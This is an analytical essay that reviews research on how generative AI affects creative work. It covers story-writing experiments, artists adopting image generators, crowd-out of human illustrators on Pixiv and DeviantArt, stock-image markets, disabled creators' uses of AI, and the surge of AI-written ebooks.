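The best-known experiment tested AI as a source of ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: one worked alone, one could request a single three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had ideas from AI.

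Raters scored the stories for novelty and "usefulness", which meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to be published as a book.

| Compared with writers working alone | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| One AI idea available | +5.4% | +3.7% |
| Up to five AI ideas available | +8.1% | +9.0% |

These gains are modest, as the 8.1% is about 0.3 points on an average novelty score of roughly 3.8. When writers had five AI ideas available, their stories also seemed better written, more enjoyable and less boring, though no funnier. The writers themselves didn't rate their stories any higher when they had AI ideas.

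Before writing, each person took a rough test of creativity that asked for ten words as different as possible. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without AI. For low scorers, access to up to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5%, and ratings of how well written the stories were by as much as 26.6%. This brought their stories level with those of the high scorers.

The stories with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored its similarity to the average of the other stories in its group, from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group without AI. The stories were probably more alike because writers stayed close to GPT-4's suggestions.

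In *Epitome*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese to demonstrate a software platform for running such studies. They report that AI ideas raised novelty by 10% to 12%, usefulness by 11% and similarity by 9% to 11%, and that less creative writers again gained the most.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the replication had only 31 writers, or about ten per group. The original study had about 100 per group, and its results imply a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points on the novelty gain. With ten per group and equally noisy ratings, the margin would be about 14 points, more than the reported gain. The replication found an effect in the same direction as the original but adds very little information about its size.

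### Later writing experiments

In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (2026), Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues asked 360 people, mostly economics students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make things just by thinking. About half, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT. Access raised the average creativity rating, but participants who had access and sent no requests did no better than those without it. Ratings were highest at around eight requests and fell after that.

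Participants decided how many requests to send, so eight isn't a recommended number. Someone who sends 15 may be stuck, and might have written a poor text however many they sent.

AI can also save less time than its speed suggests. In one experiment in Jo and Raghavan (2026), *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 200 people wrote a short story, and half of them could use GPT5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Of those with AI, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft, yet the group with AI spent 18.6 minutes writing on average, compared with 20.6 minutes for the group without it. People using AI still had to read, judge and rewrite what the model produced.

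Jo and Raghavan also varied what participants could earn a bonus for. Those rewarded for originality kept less of the model's wording than those rewarded for technical quality, and their writing scored somewhat lower on technical quality. In Atzori and colleagues' experiment, the payment scheme made little difference, but none of the schemes rewarded originality over polish. The gain a study finds may therefore depend on what its participants were trying to achieve.

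In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI does nearly all the writing. They divided the work into six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. When a different person did each stage, raters scored the stories' creativity at an average of 4.35 out of 7. When AI did every stage, the average was 5.10, but the stories were much more alike. Ratings stayed at the higher level when a person planned the story and AI wrote it, but fell when people did the revisions. The human writers were online participants who earned $3.25 for about 20 minutes' work, so the result is weak evidence about professional authors.

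Expert and lay judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing compete with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers trained models further on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases.

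Doshi and Hauser, Atzori and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used ordinary readers as raters. Experts might have seen smaller gains in the same stories. Whose opinion matters more depends on the creator, since a thriller writer needs readers to enjoy the book and a poet applying for a grant needs to convince other poets.

### Artists who adopted image generators

The longest records of individual gains come from visual art. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site. About 5,800 of these users were known to have adopted image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They used difference-in-differences to compare these adopters with artists who had not adopted AI.

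*Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (Boston University Digital Business Institute, 2024) reports that the average adopter posted about seven extra pictures in the month of adoption and 15 extra in the month after, before output settled at about 25% above its old level. The 25% is a better guide to the lasting effect, because people often play a lot with a new tool at first. However, it measures only the number of posts, so a picture that took five minutes counts the same as one that took a week.

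Zhou and Lee measured a picture's quality as its favorites divided by its views. Adopters' rate showed no statistically clear change in the first three months, but rose from 2% to 3% by the sixth, which is the often-quoted 50% increase.

Favorites per view can rise even when fewer people like an artist's work. Suppose an artist's picture gets 1,000 views and 20 favorites, a rate of 2%. The artist then switches to AI, and 400 visitors who dislike AI art stop opening the pictures. If the next picture gets 600 views and 18 favorites, the rate rises to 3% even though it has two fewer favorites. Favorites also reflect the tastes of one site's members, some of whom make AI art themselves, and a buyer or an art critic might choose differently.

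Self-selection is a problem for both results. An artist who suddenly feels inspired may post more and try a new tool in the same month, and comparing that artist with others would attribute the whole increase to the tool. Zhou and Lee tested for such bursts of interest and also built comparison groups whose earlier records closely matched those of adopters. The results held, which makes inspiration a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

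The pictures' subjects became less novel on average, while the most novel ones became more so. For example, if a group's pictures scored 4, 5 and 6 for novelty before adoption and 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 after it, the average would fall from 5 to 4 while the peak rose from 6 to 8. In the real data, the rise in the peak was only marginally significant. Visual style became less novel both on average and at the peak, perhaps because many artists used the same settings and shared model variants.

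### More novel works from more attempts

Higher peaks could mean that AI helps artists find better ideas, or just that artists who post more pictures have more chances to post an unusual one. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, using data on 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023.

The researchers first described each picture's subject in text and represented it as a point in a mathematical space, where similar subjects lie close together. They then drew the tightest boundary around the points from a group of artists. They counted works at the corners of this boundary as novel because their subjects were the furthest from everything else.

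After the open-weight model Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, artists who used AI produced more of these corner works than similar artists who didn't. The advantage averaged 2.2% over the whole period since Midjourney's release in February 2022. When the researchers recalculated the boundary as if both groups had posted the same number of pictures, the advantage became a 2.1% deficit. Higher output therefore explained the entire gain, and the researchers found no sign that working with AI also produced better ideas.

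For example, an artist might post 20 pictures a month, two of them novel (10%). With AI, the artist posts 40 a month, three of them novel (7.5%). The share of novel pictures has fallen, but their number has risen by half. Doubling the output at the old rate would have added two novel pictures, but the lower rate reduced that gain to one.

Whether viewers benefit depends on how they find pictures. Someone who looks at 20 of this artist's pictures at random will now see 1.5 novel ones on average instead of two. Someone who relies on a good curator could see all three.

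Among artists who used AI, the top tenth of contributors accounted for nearly 35% of novel works before image generators arrived and about 23% by late 2023, as more people contributed an occasional novel work. Artists who had explored few subjects before adopting AI increased their output most. Artists who had already explored many subjects posted about as much as before and seem to have kept working just as deliberately.

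A work can be novel in this sense and still be worthless. A picture that combines unrelated subjects might lie on the boundary whatever its quality, while a brilliant combination of familiar subjects would lie inside and not count. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the site caters to hobbyists. They say their findings suggest a causal effect but do not prove one.

### When good enough comes early

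Professional illustrators may respond to AI by working less on each picture. For *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 artists could use Tiamat, an image generator designed for Chinese-language prompts, and 79% of them did. The other 51, a randomly chosen control group, again worked without AI.

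The artists recorded their work, and the researchers took a snapshot every 15 minutes. Experts who didn't know which pictures involved AI scored the snapshots from 0 to 100. Artists using AI averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took an hour to reach without it. Pictures made with AI showed no clear improvement after about an hour, while those made without it kept improving for about two hours. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, the remaining difference in quality between pictures made with and without AI was too small to distinguish from chance.

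This gives artists a reason to stop early. Suppose an illustrator using AI has 68 points after an hour and could reach 72 by working another 90 minutes. Without AI, the illustrator would have 53 points after an hour and 70 after two and a half hours. The extra 90 minutes add only four points with AI, compared with 17 without it, so it makes sense to stop after an hour with AI but to carry on without it. The picture made with AI then ends up two points worse, even though AI produces a better picture for the same amount of work.

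The real artists behaved much like this. With AI, 77% spent less time than they had on their first picture, and many stopped at around an hour. Most of the measurable benefit was time saved, as access to AI cut average working time by 24 minutes relative to the control group. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, but an increase that small could easily be due to chance.

For 36% of the artists, the AI-assisted picture scored lower than the first one, and most of this group had also spent less time on it. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaker motivation. But an artist's scores vary from picture to picture, so even without AI, about half of artists would score lower the second time by chance, unless practice helped or tiredness hurt. The 36% is therefore not the share of artists whose work AI made worse. The fall in working time is better evidence of weaker motivation,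 because the researchers could compare it with the control group.

Different stakes could also change the result. Every artist received 100 yuan, and the makers of the best eight pictures in each task won 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. Artists who thought they were unlikely to win had little reason to keep improving a decent picture. A freelancer who might lose a regular client would have more reason to continue, while one paid a flat fee per picture might stop even sooner.

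### Novices and experts

Several of these experiments suggest that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger creators. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the least creative writers caught up with the others when they used AI. Atzori and colleagues used the same word test and found that its scores were related to ratings only among people writing without AI. In the illustration experiment, artists in the control group who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with only 0.13 among AI users.

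Chen and colleagues also found the largest quality gains among artists whose first pictures scored lowest, although the differences between skill groups weren't statistically significant. Part of that pattern would appear without AI, because some artists with low first scores had a bad day and would probably have improved on the second picture.

Training can even limit what people gain from AI. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports an experiment that compared design students, treated as experts, with other students at the same university. AI helped both groups come up with more creative ideas. It also helped the novices turn ideas into finished designs, but the design students took 57% longer at that stage with AI than without it, and their designs were no more creative.

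Videos showed that the design students who used AI revised their work more. The researchers think the tool's way of working clashed with routines the students had practised for years. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer tool also found that ideas were better but implementation was slower with AI.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect on time, but they measured whole illustrations. AI could plausibly speed up the beginning of a job and slow down the end. The artists in their study could save time at the start, when AI produced a detailed picture almost at once. The 57% figure applies to finishing a design, when a professional may want precise changes that a generator doesn't make easily.

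Catching up on a short task is also much easier than becoming an expert. In eight sentences, a good novelist has little room to do better than a beginner with a good idea. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 workers at the trading company IG Group. AI helped marketing specialists and software developers attempt work outside their usual roles but did not make them experts at it.

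Creators' opinions vary by field. *Fabula* (2026) reports a trial of an AI storytelling tool with 25 creative workers. Novices and people from the film industry gave it the highest scores for supporting their work, and theatre makers gave it the lowest. Experienced writers disagreed about whether it left them feeling pride and ownership. With so few participants, one or two people could have changed a field's ranking.

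Skill at using AI may matter separately from skill at the craft. Rice University's *AI tools aren’t a creativity machine on their own, Rice expert says* describes a field experiment with an organisation's employees. How much AI helped their creativity depended on how well they managed their own thinking, for example by planning a task, tracking their progress and changing tactics.

### Older tools and short tasks

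Most of these results come from tools that newer ones have since overtaken, including some that researchers published in 2026.

| Study | AI tool | What each person made |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | GPT-4 | One eight-sentence story |
| Zhou and colleagues | Image generators available up to December 2023 | Normal posts over many months |
| Chen and colleagues | Tiamat, in August and September 2024 | One illustration with AI |
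| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | One stage of a short story |
| Jo and Raghavan | GPT5-Mini | One short story or sales pitch |

The exact percentages are therefore unreliable estimates of what creators gain with the best models of late 2026. Better models probably help beginners more than GPT-4 did, and they may now help strong writers too. The experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study mostly preferred human writing at first, but mostly preferred AI writing after one change in how the models were trained.

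The reason illustrators stopped early could well apply to newer tools too. A better generator produces a good picture sooner, which makes stopping more tempting. But if it also lets an artist change a hand or a shadow exactly as intended, extra effort will be worthwhile again. The design experiments offer a little evidence that such patterns can persist after an upgrade, since professionals were still slower at the finishing stage with the newer tool.

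The findings are limited because the tasks were short, and better models won't fix that. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, lists Doshi and Hauser's study as measuring one creative task, at the end of that task. An experiment like this can't show whether someone who writes with AI for a year learns faster or forgets how to write without it. It also can't show whether five good story ideas help anyone finish a novel.

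### Music, video and games

Evidence on music comes mostly from what musicians say about their own work. *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), a survey report by Moises and Water & Music, found that 78% of professional musicians and 60% of hobbyists used AI. The most common use, at 71%, was stem separation, which splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals and drums. Only 24% generated full songs.

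Stem separation arguably isn't generative AI, so the 78% overstates how many professionals use AI to make new material. Moises also sells a stem-separation app, and its customers may be overrepresented in the survey. According to the music trade site Hypebot, 33% of the AI users had used AI to try new genres and styles, and 30% said it had improved their production quality, though no listeners judged the recordings to check this.

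*Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) followed novices who used AI for music, lyrics and cover art, from first ideas to releasing songs on Spotify. AI produced ideas quickly, but the novices struggled to choose among them and often combined pieces of several AI outputs into one song. The study shows that beginners could finish and release songs this way, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have managed it with ordinary music software.

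The figures from people in China who make video clips in bulk show high output, but they don't show how much the same people made before they used AI. Many had probably never made videos. Comparable experiments on games are scarce, and a short one would miss most of the work, because even a small game combines code, art, sound and months of testing. Researchers would have to follow small studios through whole projects, including studios that never release anything.

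## Finding benefits that sales and ratings miss

A parent might use AI to make a picture book about a child's lost rabbit. The family may love it, but nobody buys or rates it, so it never appears in sales figures or experiments. Most creative writing with AI seems to be private in this way. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classes more than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing with the company's chatbot, Claude, as personal and only 13% as work. The personal ones were mostly fan fiction, poetry and worldbuilding (inventing settings for stories or games).

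### How much AI use is creative

Creative requests are a minority of what people ask chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a random sample of messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Writing made up 28.1% of messages, but that includes editing (10.6%) and translation (4.5%), according to a blog post by co-author David Deming. All other writing made up 13%. According to De Vynck's *ChatGPT's most searched*, personal writing such as emails and social media posts was the second most common writing task, after editing, so fiction was at most half of the 13%, or 6.5%. Games and role play added 0.4%.

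Image-making has grown since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages, which includes analysing and finding media as well as making it. If the mix of writing hasn't changed much, requests for new stories, games and media make up less than about 15% of messages. That estimate leaves out brainstorming, and requests to improve a user's own poem are probably counted as editing. People sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so each percentage point was 180 million messages a week.

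Results from other sources are very different. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from users who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. *State of AI* (2026) measured the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users about their hopes for AI.

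| Source | Unit | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | Games and role play | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude users | Wanted help with creative expression most of all | 5.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | One conversation per user | Fiction, including role play | 7.1% |
| Gupta and colleagues | All conversations | Fiction, including role play | 34% |
| *State of AI* | Volume of text, Chinese open-weight models | Role play | About 33% |

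The two WildChat figures differ because 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting one conversation per user, which gives 7.1%, removes the influence of these heavy users but understates the share of users who ever asked for fiction. Someone who asks for a story in one conversation out of ten has a one-in-ten chance of being counted. Measuring the volume of text gives heavy users even more weight than counting every conversation, since a role-play that lasts all evening contains more text than hundreds of short questions.

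The sources also attract different people. WildChat required no account, which may have appealed to users who wanted explicit material, and 27% of its fiction conversations were explicit. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, so the companies may have included it in broader categories. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared Australian WildChat conversations with OpenAI's data and found that self-expression made up a much larger share of non-work conversations in WildChat.

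Online forums are also a poor guide to how often people use generative AI for a given purpose. Deming cites a Harvard Business Review ranking, based on sites such as Reddit and Quora, that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. In ChatGPT's logs, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. People presumably post about conversations that mattered to them rather than routine ones, such as looking up a recipe.

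Logs have the opposite weakness, because they record what people asked for but not what it meant to them. One WildChat user requested more than 30 versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. Gupta and colleagues think many such users enjoy the endless variations, but this user may never have got the story they wanted.

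Interviewers can ask people about such benefits directly, but Anthropic interviewed its own customers, and people who had tried Claude and given up were unlikely to take part. Claude also sorted the answers and picked quotes for staff to review. One quote came from a mute office worker in Ukraine who had built a text-to-speech bot with Claude and could now talk with friends almost live. That is a large benefit to one person, but nobody knows how many others have benefited similarly. The survey of musicians by Moises, which sells a music app, has the same problem. Polls like these can show what customers do with a product but not what share of the public benefits.

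### How working creators divide the work

Stief, Kirchner-Krath and Morschheuser (2026), in *How is Generative AI Transforming Content Creation on Social Media?*, interviewed 26 people who make pictures and videos for social media. All but two lived in Germany, and their largest accounts had between 600 and about 32,000 followers.

These creators mostly used AI to develop ideas and do small jobs. Fourteen brainstormed with it, and others used it to produce scripts or sketches. When making posts, they used it for captions, translations or pictures they would once have taken from a stock library. They then chose, corrected and checked what it produced. Sixteen complained of unsatisfactory output, which often meant several more attempts, and ten had to watch for invented facts.

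Of the 26 participants in the study by Stief and colleagues, 11 described AI as enabling them to do something. For three of them it had become the main tool, including one who said, "I couldn't draw a decent stick figure if you asked." But two of the 11 also objected to AI on ethical and artistic grounds, so people whom AI enables aren't necessarily satisfied with it. Nine of the 26 saw little benefit because they already had the skills. The study recruited only people who had used AI in their work, so it leaves out creators who refused from the start.

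### What disabled people make with AI

The clearest cases of new access come from research with disabled people. In *Designing a Generative AI-Assisted Music Psychotherapy Tool for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2026), 23 Deaf people in Korea who use cochlear implants wrote songs with a chatbot, a music generator and a display that turned the music into images. Songwriting helped them express and share personal stories. In *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing people used a similar tool as a journal over several sessions, and they gained insight into themselves and got better at managing their emotions.

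Both results are encouraging, but the Korean participants already had a strong interest in music and music therapy. Keeping any journal might also help people understand their feelings. To find out how much the AI songs added, researchers would need a comparison group who kept a written diary.

Some of generative AI's value lies in helping people tell others about their experiences. In *Creating Disability Story Videos with Generative AI*, disabled participants made videos about obstacles such as restaurants they couldn't enter and Boston tram stations without ramps, as well as about mental health and gratitude to people who had helped them. View counts would be a poor measure of these videos, since a video can succeed by persuading a single restaurant owner to install a ramp.

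AI can also help a disabled artist without being used to make the art. For *How Do Disabled Visual Artists Use GenAI Tools for Business Administration Tasks?*, Hayward, Vincenzi and colleagues (2025) interviewed five artists about using generative AI for paperwork. An artist with limited energy who uses less of it on invoices may have more left for painting, but a detector would find no AI in the pictures.

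The benefits are uneven. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research on people who speak through communication aids, which found that language models both helped and hindered them. Bennett, Shelby and colleagues interviewed ten disabled creatives for *Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text* (2024), and some had deliberately kept AI out of their work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports 2024 interviews with 15 queer artists, four of them disabled. Most disliked generative AI and refused to use it. Disabled people in the US also tend to view AI more negatively than members of dominant groups do.

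Disabled professionals may have more to lose than disabled hobbyists. About a quarter of the artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) were disabled. According to the study, art can be a more accessible career than salaried work on an employer's premises, so damage to the market for art could be especially harmful to disabled people.

### When the pictures get disabled people wrong

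A tool that lets disabled people picture their lives is much less useful if it draws stereotypes. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) cites research in which generated stories and images showed disabled people as inspirational or longing for a cure. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites another study, in which participants complained that image generators "only care to show us the wheelchair".

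Automatic quality checks mostly miss such failures. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, and two for people of short stature, one in Kenya and one in the US. A representative of each rated AI-made images of their community from 1 to 5. The organisation for people with vision impairments wanted images to show blind students in education and careers, and a correctly drawn braille display.

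The researchers tested how closely standard measures of image quality matched these ratings, on a scale where 1 means both rank the images identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Four common measures scored between −0.09 and 0.17, while a model trained on each community's own ratings scored between 0.22 and 0.50.

The difference matters when a company uses such a model to filter images. An untrained AI judge let through 95% to 100% of the images that the representatives had rated as bad, while the trained judges let through 20% to 50%. The trained judges also kept 69% to 90% of the good images. Suppose a generator makes 50 good images and 50 bad ones. A filter that keeps 80% of the good images and 40% of the bad ones leaves 40 good and 20 bad, so a third of the images users see are still bad, and they miss ten good ones.

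These figures depend on one rater per community, and the researchers had removed images with deformed bodies before the raters saw them. The image generators date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But anyone who counts pictures made for disabled users as benefits should first ask those users whether the pictures are any good.

### Second languages, hobbies and learning

Evidence on people who write in a second language comes mostly from translation logs. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) found that personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Among personal uses, translation between Urdu and English stood out in Pakistan, and creative writing stood out in Nigeria. On Claude, 44% of translation conversations were for personal reasons and 42% were for work.

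These numbers don't show whether someone was writing a story in English or reading a landlord's letter. Five of the social media creators whom Stief and colleagues interviewed translated their posts, and some creators expected to reach a larger audience by adding languages. Neither source measured whether a translation kept the writer's meaning or sounded like the writer. Researchers could test this by having people explain a story in their first language, then asking bilingual readers whether the English version matches the explanation.

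Hobbyists get some of their enjoyment from one another. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) examined 810 conversations in online creative communities and found 80 in which people shared resources, described their methods or gave feedback on unfinished work. Nobody paid for this help, so it wouldn't appear in any AI tool's sales.

Learning is harder to judge because a tool can help someone finish writing something while teaching them less. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a survey in which students with conditions such as ADHD and dyslexia commonly used ChatGPT when they struggled to concentrate or organise their thoughts. A dyslexic student in another study wondered how much people still need to learn spelling if AI corrects it. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 users, 68% said they learned more with AI, but the company acknowledges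 that people can lose skills without noticing.

### Why harms are counted better

Organisations such as NCMEC, the FBI and the IWF count harms. The law doesn't require anyone to report benefits, such as a song that helped someone grieve, and a person who enjoyed writing a song has no reason to tell a researcher. Economists tend to overlook such uses too. Deming writes that messages in which people just express themselves have "little or no economic content", although Chatterji and colleagues think ChatGPT's effect outside paid work could be at least as large as its effect on paid work.

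The available evidence therefore probably undercounts the people who benefit, but it may well overstate how much each person benefits, because studies of a creative tool attract people who want to try it. All 12 participants who tested *ADCanvas* (2026), an AI tool that helps blind and low-vision people write audio descriptions for video, already had experience making descriptions or other content, so their results can't show whether a beginner could use the tool successfully.

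Small samples add to the problem. If none of the 23 Korean songwriters had found the sessions upsetting, the true rate among similar people could still be as high as 12%. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used focus groups with 20 disabled people to study privacy and trust. Groups of that size are good for discovering what people worry about, but they are too small to show how common each worry is.

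A better study would recruit a random sample of the public, plus enough extra disabled people and second-language writers to analyse each group. Researchers would give half the participants, chosen at random, an AI tool and training, and give the others ordinary software and equal help. After six months they would compare what people made, how much they enjoyed it and whether it felt like their own work. The study would need about 350 people in each half to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who finish a project they care about.

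Researchers could also offer participants money to give up the tool for a month, which would put a rough price on enjoyment that nobody pays for. They would have to follow up with everyone who stopped using it, since people who quit in frustration are the most likely to ignore a questionnaire.

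## Measuring what happens to other creators and buyers

Artists who use AI may gain at the expense of artists who don't, and a study that only compares the two groups can't detect this. Suppose the two groups each get 100 views a day, and the AI users then take 10 views from the others. The comparison would show AI users ahead by 20 views, 110 to 90, although total views haven't changed. To find out what happens to other creators, researchers have to follow a whole market and compare it with one that AI has barely reached.

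### Illustrators and comic artists

The largest study of this kind covers Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art with more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022, an image generator called NovelAI, which produces good images in this style, became available for as little as $10 a month. In November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with 4% of new comics. NovelAI was less suited to comics because it tended to change details such as a character's clothes from one picture to the next.

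Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to test for crowd-out, a fall in what human creators post. They compared illustrators with comic artists because seasonal changes or site problems should affect both groups. The data cover roughly 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them later posted mostly AI work, so the results mainly describe people who kept drawing.

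Over the next six months, illustrators posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists. Each illustration also collected about 30% fewer new bookmarks relative to comics. Bookmarks matter because artists turn popularity into income by selling subscriptions, commissions and books.

Competition from AI pictures probably explains much of the lost attention. Bookmarks fell most for franchises (such as a game or series) that attracted the most AI pictures relative to their earlier size. Uploads also fell most for these franchises, but the pattern was weak. Illustrators whose usual subjects attracted the most AI work began drawing a wider range of franchises and avoided search tags common on AI posts.

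The effect also varied with how much illustrators had posted before. The most prolific 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least prolific half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that some less experienced artists used AI for sketches or details, though their data can't confirm this.

The estimated fall in uploads is 14.3% for illustrators who usually link to shops or paid subscriptions, and 9.4% for other illustrators. But the study's coefficients imply that uploads by these commercial illustrators held up about 6% better than those of other illustrators. Their estimated fall is larger because commercial comic artists increased their uploads by 12% relative to other comic artists, and the method assumes that, without AI, commercial illustrators would have made the same gain relative to other illustrators. That assumption fails if comic artists had their own reasons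 to post more, such as the return of large fairs where they sell their books.

The 10.1% could be too low because the study stops counting artists after their last post. An illustrator who quit in November drops out of the data instead of being counted as posting nothing in December. If AI drove more illustrators than comic artists to quit, the true loss was larger. The bookmark figure could be too high because viewers who tired of AI illustrations may have turned to comics, raising the numbers in the comparison group.

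### Withholding work or making less of it

Artists can also post less on a site without making less art. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, which launched its own image generator in November 2022 and at first made members' work available for AI training by default. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, whose work a generator can imitate, with 559 artists who made things it can't produce, such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. None of these artists labelled any work as AI-made, and the site had featured all of them before 2021.

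Digital artists posted 21% fewer works relative to craft artists. Other ways of calculating this gave drops of 10% to 19%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Part of the gap arose because craft artists posted slightly more than before.

Lin then examined 1,467 of the artists who also used Instagram. In this group, the digital artists' posts on DeviantArt fell by 24% relative to those of craft artists, but their Instagram posts fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance. Lin concludes that they withheld work from DeviantArt because they feared it would be used to train AI, not because they were making less. That fits the artists' protests at the time. However, the margin of error on the Instagram figure runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so the data don't rule out a drop in production.

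Some of the illustrations missing from Pixiv may likewise have been posted on other sites, where Kim and colleagues didn't track artists. This can't explain the loss of bookmarks on pictures that stayed on Pixiv.

Established DeviantArt members who started using AI posted 55% to 60% more. A site's total output can therefore grow while the artists who built its audience post less.

### Buyers of stock images

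Neither study covers buyers. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) covers both sellers and buyers on a large website that sells stock images to businesses and journalists. In December 2022 the site began accepting AI images as long as sellers labelled them. It kept its ban on AI images containing real brands because of copyright concerns.

This gave the researchers an unusually good comparison group. They treated each search term as a small market and compared 1,446 ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. The site charges the same for every image, so price cuts by AI sellers can't explain the results.

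| Monthly outcome where the site allowed AI | Change relative to brand searches |
|---|---|
| Active artists | +88% |
| Active artists making non-AI images | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Variety of new images | +28% to +35% |
| Predicted appeal of new images | +2% |

The site's buyers bought more images overall, and more varied ones, but substantially fewer made without AI, so AI images crowded out others even as the market grew.

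The figures also show dilution, because the number of images grew faster than sales. If new images rise by 78% and sales by 39%, sales per new image fall by about 22%. Sales per active artist fall by about 26%. Someone who can generate 50 pictures in an afternoon may accept that drop, but a photographer who pays for travel and models is much less able to make up the loss by producing more pictures.

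AI-generated pictures became most dominant in small, specialised markets, where sales also grew most in percentage terms. Non-AI artists kept more of the market for pictures of people. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, and Goldberg and Lam think this helped buyers tell AI-generated pictures from others.

The study's measure of appeal, or "quality", is narrow. The researchers trained software on sales from before AI images arrived, then used it to predict how likely each new image was to sell. The measure therefore reflects what buyers used to like and could miss growing boredom with an AI style. The study also didn't measure how long buyers searched, so it can't show whether finding a good picture became easier.

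Brand pictures are also an imperfect comparison group. Before the change, buyers bought 82% of new images for brand searches but 24% of those for other searches. Some photographers may also have moved from tennis balls to shopfronts. Each switch would count as a loss in the AI market and an addition to the comparison group, which would exaggerate the crowd-out.

### Three times as many new books

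The increase in new work has been larger in books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that monthly releases of English-language ebooks on Amazon tripled, from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Releases of travel books grew most, with nine times as many in the peak month of 2025 as in the peak month of 2022.

The researchers ran a Pangram detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly selected books and classed a book as AI if the detector found any AI text. The share was close to zero until the end of 2022, then reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. Over half of all 2025 releases contained AI text. The detector's results can be checked against the release figures. If AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, a tripling of releases would mean that two-thirds of new books were AI-made,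 which is close to the detector's estimate.

Most of these books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measured use by the number of ratings a book received, which closely tracks sales, and adjusted for how long the book had been available. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower. As the share of AI books grew, the average use of new books fell.

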